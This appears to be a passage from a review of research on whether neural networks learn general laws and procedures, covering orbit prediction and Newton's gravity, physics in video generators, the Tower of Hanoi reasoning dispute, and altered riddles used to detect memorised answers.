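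The amount of fine-tuning may explain why Zhao and colleagues' pretrained models did so badly. Zhao and colleagues ran 24,000 updates on 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples, all from a very narrow set of puzzles. Liang and colleagues made three passes through at most 5,000 examples. So much training on a few fixed pairs could have caused the larger models to stop using the second label, although nobody has tested this directly.

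Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, distinguish the skill of carrying out an operation from routing, the choice of what information each step uses. They argue that models trained to imitate standard solutions don't learn the two separately, because each step nearly always appears in the same context. Training by reward lets a model try other routes and reinforces those that work. In their string-puzzle experiments, reward training on three-step chains helped models solve new four-step ones.

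Reward training may still need some combined examples to build on. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned from worked examples and then practised problems with three to five parts. Practice helped a great deal if the worked examples had included two-part problems, but not at all if they had covered only the separate skills. This conflicts with an earlier result by Yuan and colleagues, in which reward training taught a model to combine skills it already had.

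It is also unclear whether a new operation has to appear in combinations before a model can use it in one. Kong and colleagues found that when they withheld an operation from reward training, only chains containing it, not isolated examples, repaired the resulting deficit. In Atom-Task, isolated examples were usually enough. That model was given the list of remaining operations at every step, which may have made the routing easy.

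## Planetary orbits predicted without the law of gravity

The rules of a letter cipher apply only to the cipher, but a law of nature covers much more. The law of gravity that determines where a planet will be next month also determines the force on it today. Researchers can therefore train a network to predict orbits and then check whether what it learned carries over to forces. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran this experiment. Their network predicted orbits almost perfectly but did badly on forces. (A foundation model is one trained on a large body of data so that people can adapt it to many tasks.)

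### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They varied the masses, distances and orbit shapes, and ignored the tiny pull of the planets on one another. They turned each solar system into a sequence of 1,000 positions, taken a week apart in half of the sequences and six months apart in the rest. The network received no masses, speeds or forces.

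Positions ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun. The researchers divided this range into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and treated each bin as a token. A transformer with 109 million parameters then learned to predict the next token, as a language model does.

The network's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the last position, and still about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps. The new systems came from the same simulator with the same settings, so the network was generalising within its training distribution.

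### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

Accurate predictions of this kind don't require any knowledge of forces. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. If the sun is at the origin and the long axis of the ellipse lies along x, the planet's position is

x = a(cos E − e), y = a√(1 − e²) · sin E

Here a is half the length of the long axis, and e is the eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and close to 1 for a long, thin ellipse. The angle E depends on the time t since the planet was closest to the sun and on the period T of the orbit:

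E − e · sin E = 2πt / T

One can estimate a, e, T and the ellipse's orientation from past positions, then calculate any future position without using mass or force. Vafa and colleagues generated their training orbits by solving this equation, so the prediction task required nothing more.

Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force between any two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

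The law of gravity also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't address, such as how hard the sun pulls on a planet. A network could predict orbits perfectly using either the law or the ellipses, so we can't tell from its accuracy which one it uses.

### The inductive bias probe

A small set of examples fits many rules. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some of these rules over others. To measure it, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a network on small amounts of data from new tasks and examined the copies' predictions for the remaining inputs. They call this an inductive bias probe.

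Every new task depends only on the underlying state. For a solar system, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that organises its inputs by state should give two inputs the same output if they share a state, and usually different outputs if they don't.

A simpler case is a walker on a line of five positions, who starts at position 1 and can step right, step left or stay put. The sequences "right, left, right" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. Vafa and colleagues gave each position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled sequences, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. They computed two scores:

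respecting state = probability of the same output, given the same state

distinguishing state = 1 − probability of the same output, given different states

Both scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are needed because a network that always outputs 0 respects state perfectly but can't distinguish one state from another. A transformer whose top prediction was always a legal move scored only 0.48 and 0.68. An LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a running memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

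For the orbits, the outputs were numbers calculated from the solar system's state. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar outputs for systems in very different states and different outputs for systems in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues took networks trained on moves from the board game Othello and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructions often contained errors that left the set of legal moves unchanged. The networks seem to have kept the distinctions between boards that matter for predicting the next token, but lost many of the others.

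The Othello results also give a reason for caution about the probe, because a network can score badly on it and still have learned something useful about the state. A transformer trained on Othello games scored no better than an untrained copy at respecting state (0.70 against 0.71) and worse at distinguishing it (0.62 against 0.84). Yet after further training, it could tell which player had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained copy. Across the networks tested, however, higher probe scores tended to go with better performance on new tasks.

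### Five samples and five formulas

Vafa and colleagues then tested forces directly. They fine-tuned the orbit network on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. They had rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which made the masses irrelevant. The network only had to predict a force that pointed at the sun and was inversely proportional to the square of the distance, but its predictions were poor. A simple method that received the true state and copied from the two most similar labelled points did well.

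Next they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They applied symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, to the network's predictions on five random samples, which they call galaxies:

| Source | Formula for F, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
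| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Here m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ the star's. Three of the five formulas leave out distance. The simple method led to Newton's formula on all five samples when it was given the true state as input. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

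The five formulas may not be laws inside the network, however. The simulated planets had at most a thousandth of the sun's mass, so the formula for Galaxy 2 is practically a constant. Symbolic regression may have fitted noise in bad predictions. Even then, the predictions would not have followed Newton's law.

The comparison with the simple method was also uneven, because that method received the masses and the network did not. A planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its own mass, since a planet twice as heavy is pulled twice as hard but also needs twice the force to follow the same path. To compensate, Vafa and colleagues gave the network two true forces from each test system. The missing masses can't be the whole explanation, because they didn't affect the test on our solar system. In another variant, with two bodies of similar mass whose movements do reveal both masses, the recovered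 formula was m₁ / exp(r).

Vafa and colleagues also tested three general reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each prompt, they listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, gave the force strength at ten of them without saying what the numbers represented, and asked for the rest. Most predictions were poor. Symbolic regression on the predictions gave F ∝ m₁ for o3 and Gemini, and F ∝ 1/(m₂ − 0.5) for Claude.

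Newton's law surely appeared many times in these models' training text, so their failure was in not recognising a case of it. The clues were fairly weak. In the example prompt that Vafa and colleagues print, the planet ends up only about 5% closer to the sun than it started, which changes the force by about 11%. But anyone who suspected gravity could have checked by multiplying each known number by r², which gives about 0.0212 both times in the part of the prompt shown. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

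### Whether fine-tuning is a fair test

Fine-tuning changes the network being tested. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment but left the network's parameters unchanged. They trained only a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in an internal representation, to output the force. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for a fine-tuned network. A linear probe on the raw inputs reached only 0.45, so much of the correlation depended on the network's processing of those inputs.

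Internò and colleagues also found that after fine-tuning, the deeper layers encoded speed and distance from the sun less well, while mass was unaffected. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This is a good objection to the test on our solar system, which has only one star, but it is less clear that it applies to the 10,000 systems behind the five formulas, since their stars varied.

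Symbolic regression on the linear probe's output gave a 1/r² term plus a leftover expression in r and m₂. This is closer to Newton's law than any of the five formulas, but it is a sum rather than a product and omits the planet's mass.

Vafa and colleagues had already explained that they distrust such probes because many quantities can be decoded from a representation, and a probe doesn't show which ones the network uses. A stronger test would be to edit the decoded force and check whether the predicted orbit changes to match, as Nanda and colleagues did when they removed frequencies from their addition network. People also normally adapt these models by fine-tuning them, so knowledge that disappears after a little fine-tuning may not help much in practice.

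Good results after fine-tuning can also mislead. One of Internò and colleagues' networks predicted a simulated supernova badly, and a linear probe could barely recover the explosion's energy from it (a correlation of about 0.2). Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the network learned the task from the new labels.

### Training choices that lead to a force

A network can arrive at Newton's law of gravity if its design includes enough physics. Vafa and colleagues note that Lemos and colleagues recovered the law from orbital data in 2023, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated how little physics needs to be built in.

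Each of the 7,000 coordinate bins is a token that starts training with a random vector, so neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than distant ones. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, a linear probe recovered a bin's coordinate from its vector with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents position this poorly will struggle to calculate distances, and therefore forces.

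Liu and colleagues gave their own network plain numerical coordinates instead. Small errors then accumulated until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this, because the network learned to recover from imperfect inputs.

With a history of 100 positions, the network learned a Keplerian model, which describes an orbit as an ellipse. Linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's representations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less precisely (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues cut the history to two positions, the result reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

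Two positions show very little of the curve, but they are enough for Newton's method. Over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms extend the planet's path in a straight line, and the acceleration (the force divided by the planet's mass) bends it. For example, on a circular orbit of radius 1 with Liu and colleagues' settings (Δt = 0.2 and an acceleration of 1/r² towards the sun), the planet moves from (1, 0) to (0.980, 0.199) in one step. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (0.960, 0.397). Adding the acceleration term, (−0.039, −0.008), gives (0.921, 0.389), which is correct to three decimal places.

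Liu and colleagues chose a history of two because they knew that Newton's equations need no more. Ordinary training would not have led to that choice, since networks with longer histories predicted orbits better. The task was also easier than the original one because every planet orbited the same star, so the force per unit of mass depended only on position. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the force law would generalise better to situations far from its training data, but finding the force with a probe doesn't establish that.

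Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to the original test in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They kept the tokens but described each planet's position relative to its star, and they trained the network to predict how its own representation of a planet would change from one step to the next. After fine-tuning on 25 forces per orbit, the average cosine between the predicted and true force directions was 0.544, up from 0.337 for a plain network. A perfect cosine is 1, and 0.544 corresponds to an error of about 57°. A network that had learned the law would predict forces that point much closer to the star. Some of the improvement carried over to stars of twice the mass without further training. These figures come from a single training run.

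### Collisions and falling objects in video

Similar questions arise about video generators, which learn from recordings of moving objects. For *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated videos of simple shapes that obeyed laws such as inertia and the conservation of energy. The models predicted motion and collisions perfectly when speeds and sizes were within the trained range, but failed outside it. Larger models and more data improved predictions for new combinations of familiar factors, but were not enough for the models to learn the general laws.

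Kang and colleagues found that the models imitated the closest training example. Colour mattered most in determining which example was closest, followed by size, speed and shape, so a model that had seen only blue squares and red balls would tend to treat a blue ball like a blue square. This is loosely a form of interpolation, based on a measure of similarity that has little to do with mechanics.

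Commercial generators train on far more varied video, and they have improved. *PISA Experiments* (2025) found that the models of early 2025 usually got even the path of a falling object wrong. Later that year, *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) described Google's Veo 3 producing a basketball that bounced downstairs with believable gravity and momentum. But bouncing balls are common in videos, and the prompt had included one. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same problem with a falling apple, which may fall only because the prompt described it falling.

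Video models still make errors on harder tests. In *PhysicsMind* (2026), seven models handled inertia better than the balance of a lever, but some of the motion they generated looked smooth while accelerating in the wrong direction. *Apple-π* (2026) found that models did worse when several laws applied in turn, with the speed and direction produced by one as the starting point for the next. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones governed by the same laws. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) reported that, as of September 2026, even the best models frequently broke physical laws.

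*PhysRVG* (2026) targeted the physics directly in training, using reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Some of its example videos start from frames outside the training distribution and show several objects colliding. These examples show what the model can do, but not how often it succeeds.

*Motion Without State* (2026) sets out a stricter test, in which a ball rolls along tracks of different shapes under the same law. Its speed v at height h should satisfy

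v² = v₀² + 2g(h₀ − h)

where v₀ and h₀ are the starting speed and height and g is the effective strength of gravity. A video that runs at half speed looks like one with a quarter of the gravity, so the test allows for slow motion as long as it is consistent. A bend further along the track must not affect the ball before it gets there. Copying a familiar-looking roll might be enough on one track, but probably not on many.

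Christou and colleagues compared two models that forecast a pendulum's motion from a pair of images. The first repeatedly predicted the features of the next image. The second estimated the pendulum's angle and speed once, then calculated all later motion from an equation it had learned from simulated states. For a pendulum slowed by friction, the equation reduced the typical error in the angle from 1.13 to 0.04 radians over 400 steps. Both models made identical predictions of image features, so the improvement came from using the equation to calculate the motion. When the researchers lengthened the rod without giving the second model the new length, its error in acceleration rose from 0.41 to 2.74 radians per second squared, still well below the first model's 9.91.

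## The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the orbit experiments, networks had to infer a law from examples. A puzzle's rules can instead be given in a short prompt, so researchers can test whether a model keeps applying known rules correctly until the puzzle is solved. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported that reasoning models solved small Tower of Hanoi puzzles but failed completely on larger ones. The Apple paper appeared in June and drew several rebuttals, and a revised version replied to them in November.

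### Three pegs and a recursive procedure

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time from the top of a stack and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The goal is to move the whole stack to the third peg.

To move the largest disk there, the player must first get all the others onto the middle peg, which is the same puzzle with one disk fewer. After moving the largest disk, the player solves the smaller puzzle again to put the others on top of it. If M(N) is the number of moves for N disks, then

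M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1 = 2^N − 1

Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

A player can also solve the puzzle without recursion. If the number of disks is even, the player moves the smallest disk one peg to the right, or from the third peg back to the first, then makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk, and repeats these two steps until the puzzle is solved. Each move depends only on the current position and the previous move, so the individual decisions don't get harder as the solution gets longer.

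### Collapse at eight disks

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles partly because they suspected models had already seen the standard mathematics tests. People scored higher on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, but models scored lower, possibly because the 2024 questions had leaked into their training data.

"The Illusion of Thinking" used three puzzles besides the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping forwards. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

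The main comparison was between reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A solution counted as correct if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, even if it took more moves than necessary.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and neither kind solved any of the large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Their chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles got larger until about that point and then became shorter, although most attempts were far below the token limit.

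Shojaee and colleagues then put the recursive procedure into the prompt. They expected this to help, since following a method should take less work than finding one, but accuracy didn't improve and still collapsed at about the same number of disks. They also noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made about 100 correct moves with ten disks before its first mistake, but fewer than 50 with twelve.

*BeyondBench* (2025) reports such a failure by the much smaller Qwen3-4B on seven disks. The model made 22 correct moves, put disk 5 on disk 3, and then made about 40 more invalid moves. At move 63, it wrote that all the disks had reached the last peg. The minimum is 127 moves for seven disks and 63 for six.

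### Output limits and impossible crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) is the best-known rebuttal. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. He first objects that a full list of moves soon becomes too long to write as disks are added. At about 10 tokens per move, twelve disks need around 41,000 tokens and thirteen need around 82,000, which is over the limit. In one replication, a model's output stopped partway through the list, with a note that this was to keep the answer from getting too long. An automatic grader would count this as a failure.

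In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped puzzles with more than twelve disks. But the token limit can't explain the collapse at eight disks, where the final list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens and the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models misjudge how much they can write and stop early. That might explain the unfinished lists and perhaps the shorter chains of thought, but not the illegal moves.

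Lawsen was right that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had marked models down for failing these cases. They removed those cases and replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

That early failure may have been specific to the models they tested. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, and it had little trouble with a boat for two. It also reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes about 200 crossings. This version is long but easy, because two pairs can repeatedly cross and one pair can bring the boat back without separating anyone from their agent. The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty, since the model struggled most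 with only four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work.

### Knowing a procedure and executing it

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen admits to running too few trials for firm statistics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the models whose accuracy had collapsed at eight disks, so it could write a correct procedure for any number of disks but could not reliably carry one out.

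Shojaee and colleagues answer that the program is a textbook example and probably in the training data, so writing it shows little understanding. They compare writing the program to using software in an exam on integration. Their objection is reasonable, but if the models had already learned the procedure, putting it in the prompt would add nothing. The lack of improvement would then point to a problem with execution, which is close to their own conclusion.

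To show that the problem was not specific to a famous puzzle, "The Illusion of Thinking" repeated the test with Checker Jumping, and instructions didn't help there either. However, those instructions described a search that tries moves and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to find the right moves. This made it a weaker test of whether the model could carry out given steps.

A correct program also doesn't show that a model follows the same procedure when it lists the moves itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku described the schoolbook method of addition but used a different one. A model might likewise have learned to write the program separately from learning to solve the puzzle.

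Lawsen regards writing out the moves as typing, whereas Shojaee and colleagues consider reliable execution of logical steps a part of reasoning.

### Small error rates over long solutions

Another possible explanation for the collapse is that small errors add up, as they do with carries in long sums. Lawsen mentions this argument but doubts that it reveals a fundamental limit, because it assumes that models can't recognise their own limitations and adapt to them. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then

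chance of a correct solution = p^(2^N − 1)

| Accuracy per move | 5 disks | 8 disks | 10 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of getting them all right. A model that gets 99.99% of moves right would solve the puzzle 90% of the time with ten disks but only 4% of the time with fifteen, so a sudden collapse doesn't show that the model has lost the procedure. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), networks trained on up to eight disks got at least 99.75% of tokens right with twelve, but how often they completed the puzzle varied between training runs.

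Some critics had put forward a narrower version of this explanation, that choosing tokens at random spoils long answers. Shojaee and colleagues responded by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. The model failed at eight disks. With random choice, it got 18.2% right at eight disks and failed at nine, so randomness had helped slightly.

This makes unlucky choices an unlikely cause, but the most probable token can also be wrong. There is only one puzzle for each number of disks, so testing at temperature zero gives close to a single trial per puzzle. DeepSeek-R1's scores are also about what a small error rate per move would produce. A success rate of 18.2% over the 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate, the model would succeed in about 3% of attempts at the nine-disk puzzle, or fewer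 than one in 25.

A constant error rate is still too simple an explanation. Under it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would make its first mistake at about the same point with twelve disks as with ten, but the mistake came much earlier with twelve. Raju and Netrapalli also found that the formula for independent errors fitted their data poorly. In their own test, they asked models to write the first moves of a ten-disk solution. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised answer would be useless, and gave the models a rule for choosing which disk to move, based on the position of the last 1 in the move number written in binary. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary. Its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the list of moves grew longer, and the decline followed their curve for accumulating noise. Since the rule left little to plan, this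 is good evidence that errors in execution alone can cause such a collapse.

Errors of this size can't explain the failures on puzzles with short solutions. At 99.3% accuracy per move, a model would complete an 11-move River Crossing solution 93% of the time and a 24-move Checker Jumping solution 85% of the time, yet Shojaee and colleagues saw models' accuracy collapse at about these lengths. The models probably had trouble finding solutions to those puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, and therefore in the training data.

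### One move at a time

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether long answers were the problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new prompt from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle with only four disks. They usually made legal moves but kept returning to earlier positions, which suggests that they were not following the standard procedure at all.

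Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, also removed the need for models to keep track of the disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 chose one move at a time, and software blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. Performance collapsed on smaller puzzles than when the same models wrote the whole solution at once. The models often returned to earlier positions. When they did so with eight disks, they repeated their previous moves about 40% of the time.

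Su and colleagues conclude that the models were following fixed patterns rather than reasoning. They suggest that writing the whole solution at once may be easier because a model can reproduce a sequence from its training data, while choosing a move partway through gives it less to copy. Their results come from single runs, so the exact puzzle sizes at which performance collapsed are uncertain.

### A million moves without an error

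*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) reported a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks. The system used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model not specially trained in reasoning, and made separate calls to it for each of the 1,048,575 moves. Every prompt contained a strategy for even numbers of disks, the current position and the previous move. The model wrote the next move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the next call.

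The model made a mistake on roughly one move in a thousand, so without correction it would have had practically no chance of finishing. The system therefore asked for each move several times and continued until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and has only one wrong rival,

chance of choosing the right answer = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With p = 0.999, a lead of two votes leaves about one error per million moves, which gives a 35% chance of a perfect solution. A lead of three leaves about one error per billion moves and raises the chance to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three.

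Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, and badly formatted answers tended to come with confused reasoning. The system discarded both kinds. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, although one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

The model applied a stated rule to one position at a time and wrote down the result. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves, and their software passed each new position to the next step and corrected errors. They state that they tested execution and not insight, their term for working out how to solve a problem. An ordinary program could list the moves with far less computation, but the experiment shows that a model with a steady error rate can complete a very long procedure if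 something else checks its work.

The strategy in the prompt may explain why single moves worked here but short steps failed for Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, who made only minor changes to the original prompts. The models and the voting also differed, so this comparison can't show that the strategy was responsible.

### Steps that voting cannot fix

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a case where this approach fails. They gave models the best strategy for Checker Jumping and asked for one move per call. The models almost always got most moves right, but on larger boards o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Adding votes doesn't correct these moves, because the wrong answer wins the vote. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move.

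When votes on a move disagreed, LEAD asked the model to write eight moves ahead, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and took its votes from those longer answers. This greatly improved GPT-5.2's success rate:

| Checkers of each colour | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on single moves | 20% | 100% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

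The first row doesn't decline steadily with size, as it would if every move carried the same small risk of error. Different models also had trouble with largely different moves, so the puzzle alone doesn't explain the difficulty. Pushkin and Abbé ran both o4-mini and GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting, and more reasoning might have prevented some of the errors.

### Newer models

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on the Tower of Hanoi and eight other puzzles. Accuracy was high on easy versions but fell sharply on harder ones, often by more than 50%. Longer chains of thought did not reliably help.

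Utsho and colleagues proposed that a model's performance should decline gradually if it is reasoning and collapse abruptly if it is matching patterns. But they also give the formula for accumulated errors, which predicts an abrupt collapse in the Tower of Hanoi even for a model that follows the right procedure and makes occasional mistakes. So the shape of the decline can't show whether a model is reasoning or matching patterns. Evidence about where the mistakes occur, such as Pushkin and Abbé's, is more useful.

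Later models still lose accuracy over long sequences of steps, at least on some tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D scenes in which one mechanical event sets off the next. With 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what it did on short sequences, as did Fable 5.1 working through the coding tool Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it worked through a similar tool, Codex CLI. Both tools are harnesses, software that feeds a model its inputs and carries out its actions. The models wrote programs instead of listing moves, so the output limits Lawsen described are unlikely to explain the decline.

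## Altered riddles and everyday questions put to models and people

A model can solve a famous puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi by remembering its solution, so success doesn't prove that it worked the solution out. Researchers can test for this by changing a familiar question just enough to make the remembered answer wrong. A model that relies on resemblance should then repeat the old answer instead of working out a new one from the stated facts. Its mistakes can be more informative than its score, because an answer that fits only the original question very probably came from that question.

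The changed question may also be harder or more ambiguous than the original, and either could lower the score even if the model isn't relying on a memorised answer. Some researchers therefore add a control, such as a question with the same logic in an unfamiliar setting, or also give the questions to people.

### Changed rules, numbers and alphabets

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 tasks but kept the general method of solving them. In one task, models added two-digit numbers in base nine, where each column is worth nine times the column to its right. 25 + 36 is 61 in ordinary arithmetic but 62 in base nine, because 5 + 6 makes eleven, or one nine and two left over. Other tasks included chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero. To check that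 the models had understood each new rule, the researchers also asked much simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base nine.

GPT-4 and three other models of the time usually beat chance under the changed rules but did much worse than under the normal ones. In arithmetic, some scores fell from near-perfect to near-zero. All the models added better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it.

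Still, the models that did best under the normal rules usually also did best under the changed ones, so some of their skill seems to have carried over. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. They did not test people, but expected that people would adapt given enough time.

*GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024), made milder changes to school word problems. Changing the numbers or adding irrelevant information lowered the scores of common models. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, generated their own word problems and found that models could still overlook essential statements among irrelevant ones. Reasoning models also failed once the problems were long enough.

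A dispute about analogies involved the same kind of change. In a letter-string analogy, abcd becomes abce, and the solver has to say what ijkl becomes (ijkm). In 2023, the psychologists Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed university students on several kinds of analogy, including this one. Lewis and Mitchell then repeated the letter-string test with a scrambled alphabet, whose order they gave in the prompt. People still did well, but GPT models' accuracy fell sharply.

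Webb and colleagues replied that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to count positions in a list, and that language models were bad at this for reasons unrelated to analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the scrambled problems about as well as people. This suggests that GPT-4 could find the relation between the strings but had trouble working out which letter came next. The models had not needed code for the ordinary alphabet, presumably because they had seen its order so often. So Lewis and Mitchell were probably right that the original success depended on familiar material, even if it also involved some skill at analogy.

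### Riddles with the trick removed

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave altered riddles to both models and people. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, the next day, so there is nothing to solve. Another riddle asks what has keys but can't open locks (a piano), and its altered version asks what has keys and can open locks (a locksmith, for example).

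Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, with a one-sentence explanation. A hundred adults at Princeton University each answered three riddles and three altered versions on paper, with no time limit. Another model graded the models' answers, and on a sample its grades agreed closely with a person's.

| | Real riddles | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Models: correct | 84.9% | 50.7% |
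| People: correct | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Models: looked for a trick | 82.7% | 49.7% |
| People: looked for a trick | 63.3% | 11.6% |

When the questions were made easier, people did better but the models did worse. Of the models' wrong answers to altered versions, 90.8% relied on a trick that the question didn't contain.

Expecting a trick is arguably sensible, because a question that describes an ordinary event and then asks how it was possible suggests that something needs explaining. Fascendini and colleagues reply that, even if the expectation is reasonable, the models aren't checking whether the content calls for a trick. The scoring also partly allowed for this expectation by accepting any listed alternative that resolved the question logically, so a model could say that the horse was called Sunday and the cowboy left on a Monday, and still be right. People given the same wording seldom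 looked for a trick.

A few of the expected answers are debatable. One altered question mentions a railroad crossing and then asks whether you can spell "that" without any T's. The expected answer is no, but someone who takes "that" to mean the words "railroad crossing" could reasonably say yes. Each of the 30 altered questions is worth about three percentage points, so many of them would have to be debatable to explain a drop of 34 points.

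### Remembered riddles

To find out which riddles the models had memorised, Fascendini and colleagues gave them the first 40% of each one and asked for the rest word for word. A pilot had shown that 20% was often too little to identify the riddle, and that after 60% the remainder was mostly a stock question that anyone could guess. Here are the results for six of the nine models:

| Model | Riddles completed almost word for word | Real riddles correct | Altered versions correct |
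|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
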